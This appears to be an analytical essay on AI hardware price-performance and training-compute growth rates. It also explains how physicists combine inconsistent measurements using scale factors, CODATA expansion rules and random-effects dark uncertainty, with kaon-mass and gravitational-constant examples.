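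The 49% figure is based on *bit-operations*, the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in each, so that it doesn't depend on the choice of a single number format. By that measure, the GB300 is roughly 200 times as fast as Nvidia's P100 from 2016. It costs 5.5 times as much after inflation, so each dollar buys about 37 times the performance, a gain of roughly 47% a year. In 32-bit arithmetic, the GB300 is only about eight times as fast as the P100, so performance per dollar rises by a factor of about 1.5 in nine years, or 4% a year.

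The 32-bit figure alone is a poor basis for forecasting AI training, since developers rarely train that way now. It still appears in charts such as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar*, which includes a note that real performance may be higher because modern training uses shorter formats.

Number format also explains the slowest of the older estimates. In 2022 Epoch AI reviewed earlier work alongside its own study of 470 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that most AI developers use. The earlier work included a 2019 study by Bergal, which found that price-performance doubled every 4.4 years in 32-bit arithmetic (17% growth a year), every 3 years in 16-bit (26%), and every 1.8 years in 16-bit with a combined multiply-and-add instruction (47%). Epoch AI's own data showed no clear difference between 32-bit and 16-bit, with doubling times of 2.5 and 2.3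 years. It suspected that Bergal's fastest figure was unreliable because it followed only the best chips to date, which left nine data points. Epoch AI's 16-bit sample of 91 GPUs was not large either, and the 95% interval for its doubling time ran from 1.7 to 3.6 years.

People have confused the 37% figure with the 36% annual growth in speed *per chip* in 16-bit arithmetic, which does not account for price.

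### Which chips count

The 2022 study shows how the choice of GPUs affects the estimate, because it fitted the same model to several samples from one dataset. Performance per dollar grew 33% a year for all 470 GPUs, 40% for the 26 that researchers had used to train well-known models, and 26% for those with the highest performance per dollar in the month they came out.

The AI chips improved faster than the best-value chips because the older AI chips were middling for value, while the newer ones were near the top. Part of the 40% therefore reflects researchers choosing better-value GPUs, which is why Epoch AI preferred the rate for all GPUs. A forecaster who wants to know what developers got for their money might prefer the 40%, but the gain from moving from middling to near-top value cannot be repeated.

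Estimates also differ in which hardware they cover and how they measure performance. Epoch AI dropped GPUs from before 2006 because it could not check their specifications. It also found errors in an earlier estimate from the Median Group, which then corrected them. Some older estimates cover ordinary processors and count instructions, which gives faster growth than counting floating-point operations. In Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 figures, the doubling time is 1.7 years by instructions and 2.3 years by floating-point operations.

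| Estimate | Rate per year | Doubling time | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergal, 2019 | 17% | 4.4 years | GPUs, 32-bit |
| Bergal, 2019 | 47% | 1.8 years | GPUs, 16-bit with multiply-and-add |
| Median Group, 2018 | 59% | 1.5 years | GPUs, 32-bit |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 26% (95%: 22% to 31%) | 2.95 years | Best-value GPUs each month, 32-bit |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 33% (95%: 29% to 36%) | 2.46 years | All GPUs, 32-bit |
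| Epoch AI, 2022 | 40% (95%: 25% to 57%) | 2.07 years | GPUs used in AI research, 32-bit |
| Epoch AI, AI chips | 37% (90%: 30% to 45%) | 2.2 years | AI chips, unweighted |
| Epoch AI, purchases | 49% (90%: 36% to 66%) | 1.7 years | AI chips weighted by spending, bit-operations |

Updates to the data also change these figures. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gives a rate for AI hardware well below the current ones, and a later Epoch AI analysis of training times used 35%.

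### Which price, and which speed

Most AI chips have no list price. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI estimates what buyers paid around the time each chip began shipping in volume. It lowers the price afterwards only for the H100, from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. For chips that Google and Amazon designed for themselves, it uses what the companies paid their manufacturing partners. These prices exclude the designer's margin, which an outside buyer would also pay, so a shift in spending from Nvidia's chips to Google's would raise measured price-performance even if the hardware were no better.

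Another Epoch AI comparison includes the cost of the server by dividing the price of a complete eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight. It adjusts for inflation with a price index for the data industry, whereas the purchase-weighted estimate uses consumer prices. Our World in Data debated which index to use and chose consumer prices because they reflect what else the money could have bought. Adjusting for inflation matters less than the other choices, since the 49% only falls to 45% without it.

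OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power, and the price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At the new price, renting the same chip provides about 23% less computation per dollar, regardless of how its purchase price has changed.

All of the rates in the table use peak speed, the most that a chip can do on paper. Memory, networking and software determine how much of that speed a real task gets. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li compared peak speed with capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through a task in many steps. Capacity grew 4.6× in a year, while the peak 8-bit speed of the same stock of chips grew 2.6×. Useful output per unit of peak speed must therefore have grown about 1.8×, which is more than price-performance typically improves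 in a year. This result is for running models, and the ratio could be very different for training.

The purchase-weighted rate is best for projecting how much compute a budget will buy, because it is based on the chips companies actually bought and accounts for their move to shorter number formats. However, it covers only three years, and most of the growth in that period comes from one change of chip generation. The 33% to 40% rates are based on longer histories, so a forecast for the 2030s should give them significant weight.

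### From chips to training runs

The compute of a developer's largest training run can be written as a product:

C = K × s × r × T

K is the computing power installed worldwide, s is the developer's share of it, r is the fraction of that share used for the run, and T is how long the run lasts. The growth factor of C is the product of the growth factors of these four terms, so the compute used in a run can grow much faster than the world's supply of chips.

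Chip sales, the first step in the chain, are a flow, whereas K is a stock. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5× a year since 2024, after growing about 6× in 2023. Epoch AI's article on laboratory compute estimates that the stock tripled in 2025 and that new installations that year were 2.7 times those of 2024. Both figures can be right only if the stock at the end of 2024 was about 1.35 times that year's installations. If installations then grow 2.5× in 2026, the stock grows 2.7×, because it is still catching up with the surge in sales. Its growth will keep falling towards 2.5× if sales continue at that pace.

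OpenAI's share of the world's AI computing power has been rising. The data-centre capacity it disclosed grew about 3× a year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Because newer chips do more with each watt, its computing power grew 4× a year, from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s to 1.7 million. The world's computing power grew 3× a year, so OpenAI's share grew by a factor of 1.33 a year.

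Training runs have also been getting longer. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models has grown 1.4× a year since 2020 (90% interval 1.3× to 1.5×). With r constant, the product is

3 × 1.33 × 1.4 = 5.6

Measured training compute has grown 5× a year, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6× from Epoch AI. This is slightly below the growth implied by training times and OpenAI's computing capacity, but the agreement is about as close as could be expected, given that the training times go back to 2020 and the capacity figures only to 2023. If the small gap is real, the largest run has been using a slightly smaller fraction of the developer's chips each year, which would make sense for a company serving more and more customers.

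### What the companies spend

*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Annualized, that is about a 92-fold rise in a little over three years, or 4.3× a year. OpenAI's spending has grown 3× a year.

OpenAI's spending grew 3× a year and its compute 4×, which implies that each dollar bought about 1.33 times as much compute each year as the year before. This is close to the lower hardware estimates, as one might expect from a company that rents its compute and so also pays the provider's margin. Chip sales provide a similar check on the higher estimate of 1.49×. The largest cloud companies have increased their capital spending by about 70% a year. Multiplying the two gives growth of 2.5×, the same as the growth in computing power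 sold. The 30% annual improvement that Epoch AI cites as the historical norm would give 2.2×. The match with 2.5× is partly coincidence, because capital spending includes buildings and other companies buy chips too.

Total compute spending at OpenAI and Anthropic includes inference, so it does not measure training compute. For 2025, Epoch AI splits Anthropic's compute bill into about $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for inference. If inference takes a growing share, spending on training grows more slowly than the total. When cloud providers such as Amazon sell access to Anthropic's models, Anthropic pays for the computing, whereas OpenAI did not pay for the equivalent before 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Unless an analyst corrects for this, the two companies' totals cover different things. If OpenAI's arrangements changed in 2026, its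 own series may also contain a jump that does not reflect a change in its compute use.

Rising rents can also make spending grow faster than compute. If a GPU-hour costs 30% more, 4× the spending on the same chips buys only about 3.1× the compute. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for the Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, possibly at a large premium, so growth in its spending may overstate growth in its compute.

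### Who is at the frontier, and since when

Even for a single quantity such as training compute, the estimated growth rate depends on which models are included and when the data begin. The estimate of 4.1× a year for notable models, which *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also quotes, uses data from 2010 onward, while the dashboard's estimate of 5× a year for frontier language models starts in 2020. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* gave 4× to 5× a year in 2024. OpenAI's 2018 estimate, which used data from 2012 onward, was more than 10× a year.

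The dashboard counts a model as frontier if it was among the five largest by compute when it came out, which can steepen the trend as more companies enter the race. Suppose the largest run grows 4× a year, and the fifth-largest uses a thirtieth as much compute in 2020 and a third as much in 2025. The fifth-ranked model then grows 6.3× a year, and a line fitted through all five ranks gives a rate between 4× and 6.3×. Both rates are correct, but the higher one partly reflects the number of companies competing. A forecaster who wants the size of the largest run in 2028 should use the trend in the largest run.

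Missing data, by contrast, can make estimated growth too slow. Developers of closed models have disclosed little since early 2025. Epoch AI has listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 5× growth a year, the largest run by November 2026 would be more than eight times as big. If such runs exist and nobody outside can estimate them, recent data points are too low and the fitted slope is too shallow.

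The wider supply of computing power has the same problem with start dates, as the dates in this table show.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, five largest language models at release | 5× | Since 2020 |
| Training compute, notable models | 4.1× | Since 2010 |
| OpenAI's computing power | 4× | 2023–2025 |
| Installed computing power, all major chip designers | 3.3× | Since 2022 |
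| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3× | Since August 2024 |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | Since 2024 |
| Speed of leading AI supercomputers | 2.5× | Since 2019 |
| Installed computing power, Nvidia only | 2.3× | Since 2019 |

Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports 3.3× annual growth for installed chips. Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia is only 2.3×, although Nvidia sells most of these chips. The Nvidia estimate starts in 2019 and so includes several slower years before the boom that followed ChatGPT, while the 3.3× estimate starts in 2022, so the boom makes up much of its record. The end date also matters. Epoch AI finds hints that growth in chip sales has slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, reaches buyers.

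One pair of rates in the table is harder to reconcile. If the performance of the leading supercomputers grew 2.5× a year and training times grew 1.4×, the compute used in the largest training runs should have grown about 3.5× a year, not 5×. The biggest models of 2019 may not have been trained on the biggest machines, so developers could increase compute faster by moving to those machines. That would be another one-time gain, like the one from switching from middling GPUs to the best.

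### How long the rates can stay apart

Two of the factors that make training runs grow faster than the supply of chips can only grow so far. One is the share of the world's compute that AI developers hold. Anthropic and OpenAI together probably had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and their compute grew 4× a year while the world's stock grew 3×, their share would double in about two and a half years and exceed 80% within five. Their exact share is uncertain because chips take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that buyers had received the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Of these, 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two.

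Training time has a limit too, because a developer that trains for too long ends up with a model built on old chips and old algorithms. Epoch AI put the longest worthwhile run at about nine months, which the trend would reach around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). If training time then stopped growing and the other trends continued, growth in training compute would fall from 5× to about 3.6× a year.

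If the share also stopped growing, the largest runs could grow no faster than the world's stock of chips unless developers put a larger fraction of their own chips into each run. That stock is currently growing 2.5× to 3× a year. Developers could keep growing their largest runs 4× a year only if total spending on chips and data centres more than doubled every year, from a base that Epoch AI expects to be around $1 trillion in 2027.

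## How does physics widen the error bar when measurements disagree?

Epoch AI's two recent estimates of annual growth in hardware price-performance are 37% and 49%. A forecaster who wants one number has to decide how to average them and how wide to make the error bar. Particle physicists routinely take a weighted mean and check whether the results scatter more than expected from their stated errors. If so, they multiply the mean's error by a *scale factor* calculated from the scatter. Some physicists call this factor the Birge ratio, after Raymond Birge, who proposed it in 1932.

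### From the weighted mean to the scale factor

Suppose N studies report values x₁ to x_N of one quantity, with standard errors s₁ to s_N. If the errors are independent and follow the bell curve, the most probable true value μ is the one that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ (xᵢ − μ)² / sᵢ²

Setting the derivative with respect to μ to zero gives the weighted mean,

x̄ = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1/sᵢ²

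so a study with half the error counts four times as much. Because the variances of independent terms add, the standard error of the mean is

s = 1 / √(Σ wᵢ)

The x's do not appear in this formula, so the error bar does not depend on whether the measurements agree. Two results of 10 ± 1 and 20 ± 1 average to 15 ± 0.7, and so do two results of 15 ± 1, but the ±0.7 is not credible for the first pair because its results are so far apart.

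To measure the disagreement, physicists put x̄ back into the sum they minimised and call the result chi-squared:

χ² = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² / sᵢ²

If the stated errors are right, a typical result lies about one standard error from the truth and adds about 1 to the total. The expected total is N − 1 and not N, because x̄ comes from the same results and so lies a little closer to them than the true value does. For 10 ± 1 and 20 ± 1, χ² is 50 where we expect 1. The scale factor is

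S = √(χ² / (N − 1))

which here is 7.1. Multiplying every stated error by S brings χ² down to exactly N − 1. It also shrinks all the weights by the same proportion, which cancels out of x̄, so the mean stays at 15 and its error grows from 0.7 to 5. That is half the distance between the two results.

After scaling, only the ratio of the stated errors matters, because it sets how much each study counts. The width of the combined error bar comes from the scatter between the studies' results. If both teams had reported ±2, S would have been 3.5 and the answer would still have been 15 ± 5.

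### The Particle Data Group's rules

The Particle Data Group is an international collaboration that compiles the accepted properties of particles. Cowan (2025), in *Errors on Errors*, a set of lecture slides, calls Birge's 1929 survey of the constants its forerunner. The Particle Data Group's *Introduction* to the 2020 edition of its review has three cases, depending on χ²/(N − 1):

- At 1 or below, and with no known problems in the data, the group accepts the mean and its error as they are.
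- Somewhat above 1, it keeps the mean and multiplies the error by S.
- Far above 1, it may refuse to give an average, or give one with an educated guess at the error.

There is no set threshold for "far above." *Strong Coupling Constant Determination from the new CTEQ-TEA Global QCD Analysis* (2025) compares values from three classes of experiment for the constant that sets the strength of the force between quarks, and they disagree badly. χ² is about 44 where 2 would be normal, so S is 4.7. The formula still produces an answer, but someone has to judge whether an average is meaningful.

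The group also often quotes a range instead of an average when different techniques applied to the same data give different answers, as happens with the masses of some heavy particles. Similarly, Ho, Denain and colleagues got anything from 2.7× to 20× a year for algorithmic progress from one dataset by changing the method. A physicist following these rules would probably report only that range.

Before averaging, the Particle Data Group leaves out results that later ones supersede, that rest on assumptions it questions, that overlap with other results or that come without an error. With very few exceptions, it also leaves out preprints. The rule on errors would remove Amodei's estimate of 4× a year, which has no error bar, and the rule on preprints would remove most of the published AI estimates, which appeared as preprints or web articles. The group adds an experiment's statistical and systematic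 errors in quadrature (the square root of the sum of their squares) before it calculates weights. The intervals on AI trends mostly cover statistical error alone, so we should expect them to fail the χ² test more often.

A result with a huge error bar hardly moves the mean, but it adds 1 to the count N and little information to χ², so it can hide disagreement between the precise results. The group therefore calculates S only from results whose error is below 3√N times the unscaled error of the mean.

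The mass of the charged kaon, a short-lived particle about half as heavy as a proton, shows the effect of this cutoff. In *On a curious bias* (2020), the physicist Giulio D'Agostini averages the six results that the group uses and gets 493.677 MeV (physicists express particle masses as energies), with an unscaled error of 0.0055 MeV and a χ² of 22.9 where 5 is expected. These figures give an S of 2.14, but the group's published factor is 2.4. D'Agostini attributes the difference to the group's own selections, and the cutoff is enough to explain it. The cutoff here is 3 × √6 × 0.0055, or about 0.040 MeV, which excludes a 1981 measurement with an error of 0.054 MeV. Without that measurement, χ² is 22.4 where 4 is expected, and S is 2.37, which rounds to the published factor.

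The Particle Data Group widens the error but leaves the central value alone, because a large χ² suggests that at least one experiment understated its error without identifying which one. The group therefore treats all the experiments alike. It prints S next to the result, so a reader who disagrees can divide the error by S to recover the original, or average a different selection of the listed measurements. *171Yb Reference Data* (2025), a compilation of measured properties of the ytterbium atom, follows the same practice and prints the ratio beside each mean whose error it widened. When at least three precise results disagree noticeably, the Particle Data Group also plots the sum of one bell curve per result. The plot lets readers see whether the results fall into two clusters, but the group takes no numbers from it.

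### CODATA's rule

The fundamental constants, such as the mass of the electron, pose a harder problem because equations link them and one experiment may provide information about several. A task group of CODATA, the data committee of the International Science Council, therefore fits all the constants at once. *CODATA recommended values of the fundamental physical constants* (Mohr, Newell and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 adjustment, which fitted 79 quantities to 133 inputs. The difference, 54, is the number of *degrees of freedom*, which corresponds to N − 1 for a single mean.

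The first fit gave a χ² of 109.6, which chance would produce about once in 100,000 tries, and a Birge ratio of 1.42. The Particle Data Group's reasoning would multiply everything by 1.42. CODATA instead looks for the inputs that lie furthest from the fit, and expands errors until no input lies more than two of its own (expanded) errors away. Eight inputs failed that test, and they supplied about 70% of χ². The task group then expanded the errors of whole families of inputs:

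| Inputs | Number | Expansion factor |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen and deuterium frequencies, with corrections to the theory | 54 | 1.7 |
| Measurements and theory of atoms with a muon in place of an electron | 6 | 1.7 |
| Data that determine the fine-structure constant | 6 | 2.5 |
| Everything else | 67 | None |

After this expansion, χ² was 44.2 and the ratio 0.90. The task group expanded the errors of whole families, not just the eight discrepant inputs, so that the inputs within a family would keep their relative weights. Widening a family's errors reduces its influence on constants it shares with other data, so these factors, unlike S, can change the recommended values. A common factor doesn't change the result when CODATA averages a single quantity on its own, as it does with 16 measurements of the gravitational constant and a factor of 3.9.

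The two rules can give quite different widths for the same data. Three experiments mostly determine the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism. Its inverse is about 137.035999. For the next three digits, a group in Berkeley found 046 ± 27, one in Paris 206 ± 11 and one at Northwestern University 166 ± 15. The weighted mean is 178 ± 8, and χ² is 31 where 2 is expected. The Particle Data Group's formula gives S = 3.9 and an error of 33. Mohr and colleagues multiply the errors by 2.5, which is just enough to bring the Berkeley result within two of its enlarged errors of the mean, and get 178 ± 21.

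I see no neutral way to call either of these wrong.

 

CODATA's limit of two standard errors suits a fit with 133 inputs, because a few will almost certainly lie that far out by chance. With only three results the limit is lenient, since χ² is still 5 after the error bars are widened.

### The two hardware estimates

The averaging happens on logarithms, with the standard errors read off the 90% intervals.

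| | AI chips, unweighted | AI chips, weighted by spending |
|---|---|---|
| Growth per year (90% interval) | 37% (30% to 45%) | 49% (36% to 66%) |
| Log₁₀ of the yearly factor | 0.1367 | 0.1732 |
| Interval in logs | 0.1139 to 0.1614 | 0.1335 to 0.2201 |
| Standard error | 0.0144 | 0.0263 |
| Share of the weight | 77% | 23% |
| Distance from the mean, in standard errors | 0.58 | 1.07 |

The weighted mean is 0.1451, or 40% a year, with a standard error of 0.0126. Squaring and adding the distances in the last row gives a χ² of 1.48. With two results, N − 1 is 1, so S is √1.48 = 1.22 and the scaled error is 0.0154. This widens the 90% interval from 33%–47% to 32%–48%, a change that hardly matters to any forecast. Under CODATA's rule, the errors would not be scaled, since both estimates lie well within two standard errors of the mean. Chance alone would produce a χ² at least this large about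 22% of the time.

The arithmetic is correct, but the two inputs measure different things, so the 40% doesn't estimate any particular quantity. If Epoch AI had ten times as much data for each input and the central values stayed the same, both standard errors would shrink by a factor of about 3.2 and S would rise to 3.8, so the result would still be 40% with an interval of 32% to 48%. More data could never narrow the interval, because its width would come from the difference between the two definitions.

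S also can't detect an error that the estimates share. Epoch AI produced both figures, and if errors in its chip prices affect both trends alike, the estimates shift together and the scatter does not change. The scaled interval also doesn't capture the change in growth rate over the period behind the 49% figure, since the rates for the two shorter windows both lie far outside it.

### One factor for every study

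Applying S assumes that every study understated its error by the same factor. That is plausible for repeated runs on one instrument. Trassinelli and Maxton (2024) point out in *A minimalistic and general weighted averaging method for inconsistent data* that it is much less plausible for different laboratories, because each has its own systematic errors.

Their simulation shows how one bad result can distort an average. They generated measurements of a quantity whose true value was 1, each with an error of 0.1, and added an outlier at 1.5 with a stated error of only 0.033. The weighted mean was 1.166 ± 0.019. Scaling by S = 2.9 widened the error to 0.054, which still left the mean about three errors from the true value. The large S correctly indicated a problem, but scaling the error did not correct the mean, which the outlier had pulled too high.

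Trassinelli and Maxton prefer a method, first proposed by Devinderjit Sivia in 1996, that treats each study's stated error as a lower bound on its real error. A study far from the others therefore loses most of its influence on the combined estimate. On the same data, this method gave 1.018 ± 0.047. Its interval is wider than the ordinary formula's even when the stated errors are correct. On simulated data of that kind, it reported an error of 0.047, where the ordinary formula gave 0.022.

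The Particle Data Group draws on a comparison of averaging methods by Barry Taylor, who worked on the fundamental constants. Taylor found that when one result disagrees with the rest, the lone result is right and the others are wrong fairly often. A method that discounts outliers does well in a simulation where the outlier is wrong by design, but badly when a new and better experiment is the first to get the right answer. Taylor concluded that the choice of which data to include matters more than the choice of averaging procedure. This seems right for AI trends, since a recent study that disagrees with five older ones may be the only one to cover the recent period.

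A middle course is to give each stated error its own uncertainty. *Implementing Errors on Errors* compares two versions of this idea, one by D'Agostini and one by Cowan, and finds that they share the same structure even though they come from rival schools of statistics. Both also require a judgement about how far to trust each study's error bar.

### Too few results

With two results, S is the gap divided by the combined standard error, and a single gap is a poor guide to whether the stated errors are correct. If both were correct, there would still be a 32% chance that S exceeds 1, in which case the rule would widen the error unnecessarily. If both were half the true errors, there would be a 38% chance that S falls below 1, in which case the rule would leave the error unchanged.

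D'Agostini notes that the same S is stronger evidence of a problem when more results are averaged. Chance alone would produce a χ²/(N − 1) of at least 2, or an S of at least 1.4, 14% of the time with three results, 2.9% with 11 and 0.09% with 31. D'Agostini also knows of no case in which physicists used an S below 1 to shrink an error, so the practice tends to produce wide error bars.

A Bayesian version of the rule treats the common factor as completely unknown and infers it from the data. Under Trassinelli and Maxton's formula, this multiplies the error by S and by √((N − 1)/(N − 3)), where N is the number of results. The second factor is 1.07 for 16 results and 1.7 for four, and it has no finite value for three or fewer.

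Two results are still enough to give an interval, because the underlying curve (Student's t with one degree of freedom) has very long tails but a definite middle 90%. For the hardware estimates, the interval runs from 12% to 75% a year. Over five years that is a gain of 1.7× to 16×, compared with 4× to 7× using the ordinary scale factor. The wide interval is too pessimistic because it ignores how large the stated errors are, and Epoch AI's resampling of the data provides some evidence of their size. But it does show that the narrow interval is narrow mainly because it relies on the stated errors, and hardly at all because the two estimates agree.

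D'Agostini accepts the scale factor as a quick way to get a rough range but objects to using it when much depends on the answer. With two or three estimates, the usual number in AI forecasting, it is best read as a warning that the estimates may conflict.

### The order of combining

An ordinary weighted mean doesn't depend on how the results are grouped. Averaging four results and then adding five more gives the same answer as averaging all nine at once, because the weights add up. Scaling the error bars makes the answer depend on the grouping, as D'Agostini noticed in the kaon data.

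One of the six kaon results, published by Gall and colleagues in 1988, was already an average of four values. These had a χ² of 7.0 where 3 is expected, which happens by chance about 7% of the time. The team scaled its error by 1.52 anyway, from 0.0067 to about 0.011 MeV. D'Agostini then combined the same measurements in three different ways, applying S each time the rule called for it:

| Order of combining | Kaon mass (MeV) |
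|---|---|
| Gall's scaled average with the five other results | 493.677 ± 0.012 |
| All nine single results at once | 493.664 ± 0.011 |
| Eight results from before 1990, then the 1991 result | 493.671 ± 0.028 |

Gall's scaling cut the weight of that team's result by more than 60%, and the average shifted towards a rival measurement by about the size of its own error bar. Applying S therefore leaves the central value of the original average unchanged but shifts any later average that uses the scaled result. The error in the third row is two and a half times as large as in the second, from identical data.

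D'Agostini recommends starting from the individual results. That is not enough for the kaon, because the two most precise values, 493.631 and 493.696, each lie more than four errors from the joint mean. Most likely only one of them is right. D'Agostini's more careful analysis agrees with the first row, which D'Agostini calls a curious coincidence.

Published AI estimates are often already averages of this sort. Scher combined slopes from many score levels into one rate, and the Rosetta Stone analysis averaged over three families of models. Anyone who pools the published rates inherits whatever widening or weighting went into them, so it is safer to start from the individual slopes where the study lists them.

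Combining estimates from small groups of data can also mislead. D'Agostini drew 16 random numbers from a bell curve with a true mean of 3, and together they gave 2.79 ± 0.22. Splitting them into two halves, estimating each half's standard error from its own scatter, and recombining the halves gave 2.61 ± 0.17. Doing the same with four groups gave 2.55 ± 0.14. Each split moved the answer further from the truth and made it look more precise. This happens because a few numbers sometimes lie close together by luck, and such a group gets a small error and a large weight. Scher's trend lines are each fitted to between two and eight models, so weighting them by their fitted errors would favour the lines whose points happened to line up.

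## When is it better to add a hidden error than to scale the stated ones?

Adding the same amount of hidden error to every study is better than scaling when systematic errors that nobody listed, such as a miscalibrated instrument or a debatable choice of method, are larger than the stated errors. Scaling only multiplies the stated errors, so a study that reports a tiny error keeps its large weight even if it also has an unlisted one. Medical researchers usually add a hidden error when they pool clinical trials.

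### The random-effects model

The random-effects model splits the result of study i into three parts:

xᵢ = μ + λᵢ + εᵢ

Here μ is the true value and εᵢ is the ordinary error, whose typical size is the standard error sᵢ that the study reports. The new term, λᵢ, is an offset specific to that study. The model assumes that the offsets come from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation τ. Metrologists call τ the *dark uncertainty* because the offsets show up only when several studies of the same thing disagree.

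The variance of each result is now sᵢ² + τ², so the weights become

wᵢ = 1 / (sᵢ² + τ²)

and the standard error of the mean is 1/√Σwᵢ, as before. If τ is zero, this is the ordinary weighted mean. If τ is much larger than all the stated errors, every study counts about equally.

The usual way to estimate τ comes from a 1986 paper on clinical trials by Rebecca DerSimonian and Nan Laird. Costello and Watts (2023), in *Underestimating the uncertainty of aggregated results*, write it out for physicists. With ordinary weights wᵢ = 1/sᵢ², and χ² calculated around the ordinary weighted mean,

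τ² = (χ² − (N − 1)) / (Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ²/Σwᵢ)

The numerator is the amount by which χ² exceeds the value we expect from the stated errors. The denominator is how much each unit of τ² adds to the expected χ².

Three invented results, 10 ± 1, 14 ± 2 and 18 ± 4, have ordinary weights of 1, 0.25 and 0.0625. Their weighted mean is 11.1, and χ² is 6.29, where we expect 2. The excess is 4.29 and the denominator is 0.5, so τ² = 4.29/0.5 = 8.57 and the hidden error τ is 2.9.

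| Treatment | Share of weight (10, 14, 18) | Mean | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated errors only (τ = 0) | 76%, 19%, 5% | 11.1 | 0.9 |
| Errors scaled by S = 1.8 | 76%, 19%, 5% | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| τ = 1 | 66%, 26%, 8% | 11.7 | 1.1 |
| τ = 2.9 (the estimate) | 46%, 35%, 18% | 12.9 | 2.1 |
| τ = 10 | 35%, 34%, 31% | 13.8 | 6.0 |

Scaling leaves the mean at 11.1, while adding a hidden error pulls it towards the plain average of 14.

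If the three stated errors had been equal, the two methods would have given identical answers, because the formula above reduces to s² + τ² = S²s². The choice of method therefore matters only when some stated errors are much smaller than others. It hardly matters for the two hardware estimates of 37% and 49% a year, whose standard errors are within a factor of two of each other. Their random-effects mean is 41% a year with a 90% interval from 32% to 50%, and all three figures are within two points of the scaled result.

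### Sixteen measurements of gravity

The gravitational constant, G, sets the strength of the attraction between any two masses. Laboratories measure it from the pull between pieces of metal small enough to move around. This pull is so weak that G is by far the least precisely known of the commonly used constants. Values below are in units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻².

*Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant of Gravitation* (Merkatas, Toman and colleagues, 2019) analysed 16 measurements of G published between 1982 and 2018. Their standard deviation was 0.00109, about four times the median stated error of 0.00026. As far as anyone knows, G does not vary between laboratories, so the extra scatter is almost certainly experimental error.

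CODATA's rule gives an expansion factor of 3.9 for these data because of a single experiment. The 2014 result from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), near Paris, is 7.8 times its stated error above the weighted mean, so that error must be multiplied by 3.9 to bring the result within the permitted two errors. Merkatas and colleagues think this rule is too strict. Even if all 16 laboratories had stated their errors correctly, there would be a 53% chance that at least one result fell more than two errors away. A factor of 2.8 is enough for the data to pass the usual χ² test. The most likely factor is 3.5, with a 95% interval from 2.2 to 4.6, so the right factor is quite uncertain even with 16 results.

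| Method | G | Standard error | Hidden error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated errors multiplied by 3.9 | 6.67429 | 0.00015 | – |
| Random effects (DerSimonian and Laird) | 6.67399 | 0.00025 | 0.00056 |
| Two levels of hidden error | 6.67408 | 0.00024 | 0.0004 and 0.0011 |

Adding a hidden error lowers the estimate of G by 0.00030, twice the standard error from scaling, because it changes the weights. The two 2018 results from one Chinese group, which have the smallest stated errors, drop from 47% of the weight under scaling to 17% in the random-effects mean. The four least precise results rise from under 1% to about 10%.

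The last row of the table shows the method Merkatas and colleagues propose. They object that the ordinary model adds as much hidden error to a result near the consensus as to one far from it. Their version has two levels of hidden error (dark uncertainty) and calculates the probability that each result belongs to each level. To decide how many levels to use, they predicted each measurement from the other 15 and scored the predictions. Two levels scored best, but their lead over one level was smaller than the uncertainty in the scores.

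This method gives the BIPM result the larger hidden error because that result lies far from the others relative to its stated error. It would do the same if BIPM were right and most of the other laboratories were wrong.

Merkatas and colleagues also compared 14 ways of averaging the data. The spread among their results was 78% of the typical standard error the methods reported, so an error bar from any one method leaves out a substantial part of the uncertainty.

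### Which model fits gravity better?

Two later analyses found that scaling fits the G data better than a hidden error does. Bodnar and Eriksson (2021), in *Bayesian model selection*, compared how probable the data are under each model. Their method uses two of the 16 results as a starting point and compares the models on the other 14. The data were more probable under scaling for 107 of the 120 possible starting pairs, but the typical odds were only about 2 to 1, which is weak evidence.

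Kumar (2026), in *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic in measurements of the gravitational constant*, used a different criterion and found relative weights of 0.58 for scaling and 0.10 for adding a hidden error. When Kumar fitted a scale factor and a hidden error together, the best-fitting hidden error was zero. These results rank the models for these 16 measurements but give little evidence about why the laboratories disagree. *Model selection in the average of inconsistent data* (2020) points out that a hypothesis can be accepted or rejected only relative to its alternatives, and a model that nobody tried might fit better than both.

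This kind of comparison can fail with fewer results. Bodnar and Eriksson also tested it on simulated data for which they knew the right model. With five uncorrelated results, it selected random effects whichever model had produced the data. With ten, it selected the right model at least roughly 70% to 80% of the time. Most quantities in AI forecasting have fewer than five independent estimates, so an analyst has to choose the model by thinking about where the hidden errors come from.

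### What the wrong choice costs

Bodnar and Eriksson describe an earlier simulation that tested each model on data generated by the other. When the data came from the scaling model, the 95% intervals from random effects still contained the true value about 95% of the time. When the data came from the random-effects model, Bodnar and Eriksson give the coverage of the scaling intervals as "roughly 0.45%".

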